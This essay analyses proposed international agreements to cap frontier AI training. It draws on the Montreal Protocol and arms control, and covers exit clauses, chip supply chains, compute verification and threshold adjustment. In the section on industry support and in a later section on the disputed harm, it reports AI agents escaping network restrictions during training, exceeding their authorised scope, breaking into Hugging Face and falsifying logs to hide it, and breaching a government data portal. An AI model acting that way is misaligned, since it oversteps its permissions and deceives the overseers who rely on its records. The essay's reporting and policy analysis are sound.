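A treaty that starts with strict limits also needs a second step, deciding when to loosen them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this step for a cap on training signed by China and the members of NATO. None of the existing treaties Finke surveys, including the Montreal Protocol and several arms-control agreements, sets conditions for ending completely once it has achieved its purpose.

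Finke compares several ways to end or relax the cap:

- With a fixed expiry date, everyone would know when the limit ended. But companies that expected no renewal could spend the time preparing for a rush of development, so the risk might return all at once.
- A council of experts could decide when the risk was low enough. Governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most, and so hesitate to give it that power.
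- The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific safety problems. This would be clearer, but companies would have a reason to meet the letter of the list without making AI safe.

The recommendation combines some of these. The cap would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation set up at the start would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing it. Finke ranks accuracy about the risk first among the qualities such conditions need, followed by national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

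States could still leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the shortest time taken so far to build a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to leave before that country caught up. The ozone and climate treaties require a year's notice, and Finke reports that most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study require more than four months.

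A short notice period makes the treaty easier to sign, but it protects members unequally. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Either country would have four months to respond if the other gave notice, but China would start from behind. China might therefore want a longer period, or some way to verify that nobody was preparing in secret.

### Where the proposals disagree

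The proposals disagree partly about how dangerous frontier AI is and how soon governments must act. If strong limits are urgent, the median gap of more than 11 years between a framework convention and its first protocol taking effect is far too long. A convention at least gives officials somewhere to meet and share information if strong limits are not urgent or governments would refuse them anyway.

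A framework convention can begin with whichever states are willing, but a cap on training achieves little without the United States and China. The If Anyone Builds It draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. This might persuade other states to join, but only if the countries that make the chips had already joined.

The starting point also determines what happens if the next negotiation fails. Under a thin convention, a deadlock leaves frontier AI without limits, which suits any government that opposes them. If the treaty starts with a cap that has no expiry date, a deadlock keeps the cap in place, and governments that want to relax it must persuade the others. If the cap has a fixed expiry date, a deadlock again favours opponents, who can wait for the cap to lapse. A government that expects to oppose limits later therefore has good reason to prefer a framework convention now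 and to resist any clause that would make a protocol compulsory.

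## Which of the conditions frontier AI shares

The ozone treaty at least partly met all nine conditions for tightening. Frontier AI today clearly meets one, partly meets four, and lacks four.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few decisive actors | Present | Two leading states and one chip supply chain |
| Leading states gain from acting early | Absent | Stopping alone gives up a lead and removes little risk |
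| Affordable substitutes or industry support | Partly present | No safer substitute, but some companies want a slower pace |
| Accepted measurement of harm | Partly present | Visible incidents, but no agreed estimate of the larger risk |
| Costs for outsiders | Partly present | Chip export controls exist, but accepting limits doesn't lift them |
| Payments to losers | Absent | Only proposals |
| Verifiable conduct | Partly present | Large training runs, but hardly deployment or research |
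| Tightening without new ratification | Absent | No treaty has such a rule for AI |
| Mandate with a deadline | Absent | No talks on limits |

These verdicts apply to limits on training or releasing the most capable models. Governments could agree on milder duties, such as reporting accidents, even if far fewer of these conditions were met.

### A few companies and one supply chain

Frontier AI depends on specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. DuPont, by comparison, made at most a quarter of the world's CFCs.

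The chips are also fairly easy to trace once they leave the factory. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the computing power is in a small number of large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The United States and China lead in both AI and world politics, so Barnett thinks they could reach an agreement with each other and then bring in their allies.

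But the leaders are not far ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the American frontier, and the next country perhaps a couple of years behind the United States and China. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Barnett notes that the largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

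A few companies decide whether a new frontier model is built, but a great many people could use it after its release. The condition holds for a treaty that limits training, but it would not hold for one that tried to control models already in circulation.

### Who gains from stopping first

The American government estimated that the United States would gain more than a trillion dollars from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Nobody has made a similar case for one country stopping AI development on its own. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a disadvantage without making it much safer. If an insecure AI system would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, for example, it would do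 so whichever country built it.

A small example shows how this affects the incentives. Suppose two imaginary rivals, Norland and Sudland, are the only states that can build frontier AI. A state that races ahead alone gains 5, and the other loses 5. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. Norland's expected result is then as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Only Norland races | Only Norland stops | Both race |
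|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3 | −7 | −2 |
| 10% | 0 | −5 | −15 | −10 |

At a 2% risk, Norland does better by racing, whatever Sudland does. At 10%, it would rather stop, provided Sudland stops too. Stopping alone is Norland's worst result in both rows, though it could be better than racing if a second racer added a lot to the danger. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about the incentives can disagree about a treaty. With a low estimate of the risk, each state wants to race, but above 5%, each wants to stop if it can be sure the other will too, so the problem becomes one of trust and verification.

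Washington and Beijing currently behave as if the risk were low. Former US official Chris McGuire argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, benefit a country whatever the other side does. But the condition matters for limits on development, and it is absent there.

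### No safer substitute, and divided companies

Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, but no developer can offer AI that gives the same benefits as the next frontier model at a clearly lower risk.

The nearest thing to a substitute is to keep using current AI. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models and building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They accept that the halt would still mean losing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also think it might have to last decades, because researchers do not know how to make very advanced AI reliably do what people intend. DuPont, by contrast, had expected to need only about five years for its substitutes.

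Companies' positions are mixed. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, just as they already lobby against regulation, partly because their leaders tend to be the people who believe most in AI's benefits. He also cites a report that one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

A month after Barnett's paper, several of the same companies' leaders called for a slower pace. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate with each other, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to do the same. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

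OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Both decisions slow OpenAI in its race with competitors, but it can end the pause whenever it judges its safeguards good enough. Companies can also drop voluntary promises. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate in February, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

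This resembles DuPont's position in 1986, when it accepted common rules but not deep cuts. Some of the support is probably sincere, because a company that thinks the pace of AI development is dangerous has good reason to want rules that also bind its competitors. The support counts as partial industry support, and it hasn't been tested against a specific limit.

### Disagreement about the harm

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's scientific panels. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on nearly 100 experts and an advisory panel of about 30 countries. The experts agreed on many present harms, such as fraud and fake images. The report described a range of opinions on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, from implausible to likely.

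Surveys show the same spread. In one from 2023, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at all tasks. The rest put the chance lower. In the Norland example, a state's best choice changes within this range.

According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents may do for AI some of what the ozone hole did for CFCs by giving governments more concrete evidence of the danger. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other, but the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to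 make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to pass on.

Negotiators also lack a good unit for the harm. The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by the damage it could do to ozone, but nobody can calculate the danger of a training run like that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a direct ban on dangerous AI "intractable" for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It uses large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI.

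A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate* suggests making tests of dangerous capabilities legally binding, so that a model could not be sold if its capabilities exceeded a set level. Such tests would measure the danger more directly than computing power does. But the commenter concedes that suitable tests are hard to write while the systems change so fast, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. The condition is partly present, but weaker than it was for ozone in 1987.

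### Chip controls as a cost of staying out

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China and other countries, which shows that control of the supply chain can put a country at a real disadvantage. A state could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by joining the treaty or by proving that it met the limits, but a country that accepted a cap on AI training today would gain no right to buy chips.

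Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporting countries could verify how buyers used their chips, they could replace bans on whole countries with rules against particular uses. Their companies would sell more, and buyers would have a reason to accept inspections. Scher and colleagues would apply export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside their proposed agreement.

These controls have limits that the ozone rules did not. Smugglers can move chips, and a country that expects to lose its supply has a reason to build its own factories, which would eventually weaken the controls. Probably no one could use them on the United States, because the places it relies on for parts of the supply chain, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are allies and partners that are unlikely to cut it off. The forum comment also suggests restricting market access, and a large market such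 as the EU could restrict even American companies. No government has made market access depend on accepting limits on frontier development, so this condition is only partly present.

### Who would need compensation

The ozone fund paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching chemicals. An AI treaty might have to compensate the United States, the richest country in the world, for giving up its advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Money is unlikely to make up for that, but security guarantees or Chinese concessions on other issues might.

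Access is the obvious thing to offer other states. Scher and colleagues propose giving members security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would combine shared benefits and domestic regulation with limits on what outsiders can buy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) notes a common objection that such clubs risk making the gap permanent between states that have the technology and states that don't.

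Tradable permits could also be a way to pay countries for taking part. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) outlines a market in permits for frontier computing, with random audits and rising penalties. If governments divided the permits by country, one with no frontier developers could sell its share, though it would be selling permits it was never going to use, much as the former communist countries did with their spare emissions allowances under Kyoto. No payment scheme of any kind exists yet, so the condition is absent.

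### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and make sure that nobody is hiding others. These tasks are at very different stages.

For known sites, research has moved quickly in the past year. A meter outside the chips can detect training that a company has hidden among ordinary use of a model, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The method looks for synchronous training, in which many chips work in step. A statistical test that inspectors can check at any time catches most long runs of hidden training within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current of a working Nvidia H200, a chip used in large data centres, during training, ordinary use and tasks unrelated to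 AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data going in and out of a cluster in a form that both sides can trust, but this is still only a design.

No one has tested any of this against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade monitoring on or beside the chips until engineers make substantial progress. They think interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work could start much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits by inspectors as possible now, but the strictest audits, which include taking sample chips apart, as still out of reach.

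Finding hidden sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody has tried to conceal it. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the electricity that 10,000 chips need, but missed all the smaller ones. That is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. A state that hid its site carefully might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

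The following arithmetic shows how much a hidden site could do if every H100 ran at full speed. Real training runs usually take two or three times as long.

| Chips | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooled plant | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
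| 100 | None; fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days | 32 years |

Scher and colleagues would start their ban at 10²⁴ operations, as the *If Anyone Builds It* draft does, and a hidden container of chips could exceed that within a year. If the ban started at 10²⁶, a violator who wanted to exceed it quickly would need a site large enough for inspectors to find. Whether inspectors can enforce a limit therefore depends heavily on how low it has to be.

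They could do much less about models that already exist. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all current rules based on computing power apply to training models, not to running them. Barnett points out that developers make many copies of a model during training, so no state could prove to another that all of them had been deleted.

Limits on research are about as hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods. Scher and colleagues are fairly hopeful because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview many of them. Interviews would help much less if AI systems took over the research.

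### An adjustment rule for a computing limit

No treaty yet has a rule for tightening limits on AI without new ratification, but negotiators could base one on the Montreal Protocol. However, a limit on computing power gets weaker even when nobody changes it, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms. A model trained with the same number of operations is therefore more capable each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

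Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations from January 2027. To keep banning equally capable models, members would have to lower the limit as follows.

| January | If efficiency improves 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

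The Montreal Protocol's procedure would be too slow for this, because its two six-month waiting periods add up to about a year. If efficiency improved tenfold a year and a government proposed the right limit in January 2028, the limit would be ten times too high when it took effect in January 2029.

A workable rule might combine a default cut with a faster vote on further cuts. The limit would fall by two-thirds every January unless members voted to stop it, just as the last cut in the 1987 protocol was to take effect unless members blocked it. An expert panel would estimate the actual gain in efficiency twice a year. If the gain was larger than the default allowed for, members could cut the limit further by a two-thirds vote that included both the United States and China. The further cut would take effect after thirty days. Requiring both countries' votes would let either of them block further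 cuts, but both would probably insist on that power.

Even a good rule would work for only a few years. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but if efficiency improved threefold each year, that allowance would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. This is why they want to restrict research as well as computing power.

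Developers could also get around the limit. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to get frontier abilities from a run that stays below a threshold, including building on parts of existing models and letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Lowering the threshold would not stop them, so members would have to change what counts as training, much as the ozone treaty's members needed amendments each time industry moved to a new chemical.

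At the same time, regulators would have a reason to raise the threshold if it triggered checks instead of a ban. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 of those will have passed 10²⁶. An agency with a fixed budget would want to examine fewer models just when more efficient algorithms made it necessary to examine more.

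### No date for talks on limits

The last condition is the easiest to judge, because no group of governments has agreed to negotiate limits on frontier AI by any date. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the new dialogue with China as a way to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. He did not mention a treaty. McGuire told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

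A deadline would cost little to add, as the 1985 resolution on CFCs shows, but governments would first have to want a second negotiation.

### Seven or eight doublings

CFC production was growing by a few per cent a year in the 1980s. At 3% a year, it would have risen by about 8% in the thirty months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, so limits based on 1986 figures were still sensible when governments adopted them.

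AI advances on a shorter timescale. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to several recent estimates, this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double seven or eight times in thirty months. If AI systems could manage a one-hour task when governments signed a framework, they would be able to manage one of about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, when governments adopted the protocol. This calculation extends the trend and is not a forecast.

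The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the average over 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Over thirty months, the faster rate would multiply task length by about 1,200 and the slower one by about 20. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models have reached. Nor does an increase in task length mean a proportional increase in danger.

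Even the slowest of these rates would be a problem for a treaty, because negotiators would choose rules for one generation of systems and apply them to a later one. The median gap between a convention and its first protocol is five years and eight months. A four-month doubling time would give seventeen doublings in that period, too many for the extrapolation to be meaningful.

Faster evidence of harm could also help. Evidence on ozone took years to accumulate, whereas a few months of accidents in 2026 led company leaders and two rival governments to discuss precautions. The older cases can't show whether faster evidence would make up for faster change, because none of them involved a problem that grew this quickly.

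### Closer to arms control than to pollution

In an exchange under a post by Tom Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that ozone is a poor guide to AI because it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that frontier AI also comes from only a handful of companies. Both points are fair, but the largest difference between the two cases is that no government expected a military advantage from CFCs.

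Both the United States and China see AI as a strategic advantage, which affects nearly every condition. States that fear falling behind will not act first or readily let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett notes that even a state with no secret project would have to prove that it has none. Foreign stations could detect illegal CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission, but a training run releases nothing they could detect in the same way.

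Arms control may therefore be the better comparison. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But in 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, seeing it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In one account that Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. China could likewise see a proposal to freeze AI while American companies lead as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

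But AI doesn't fit this comparison neatly either. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Among the differences they raise most often are that AI is software, changes very fast and is built by private companies, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Chips also have far more ordinary uses than plutonium, so a limit has to separate dangerous from harmless work on the same machines.

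Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful when the two cases differ, partly because it shows what will not work. Treaty procedures, for example, can transfer even where the incentives do not. Expert reviews on a fixed schedule, cuts that happen by default and separate majorities for rival groups would work the same way for computing limits as for chemicals. Arms control already has similar procedures. In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals, and the change bound every member the following June without new ratifications.

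But the members of that convention had already agreed to give up chemical weapons and only had to update a list. A similar rule for AI could let the United States and China tighten a computing limit within weeks, but it would not give either country a reason to accept the limit in the first place.
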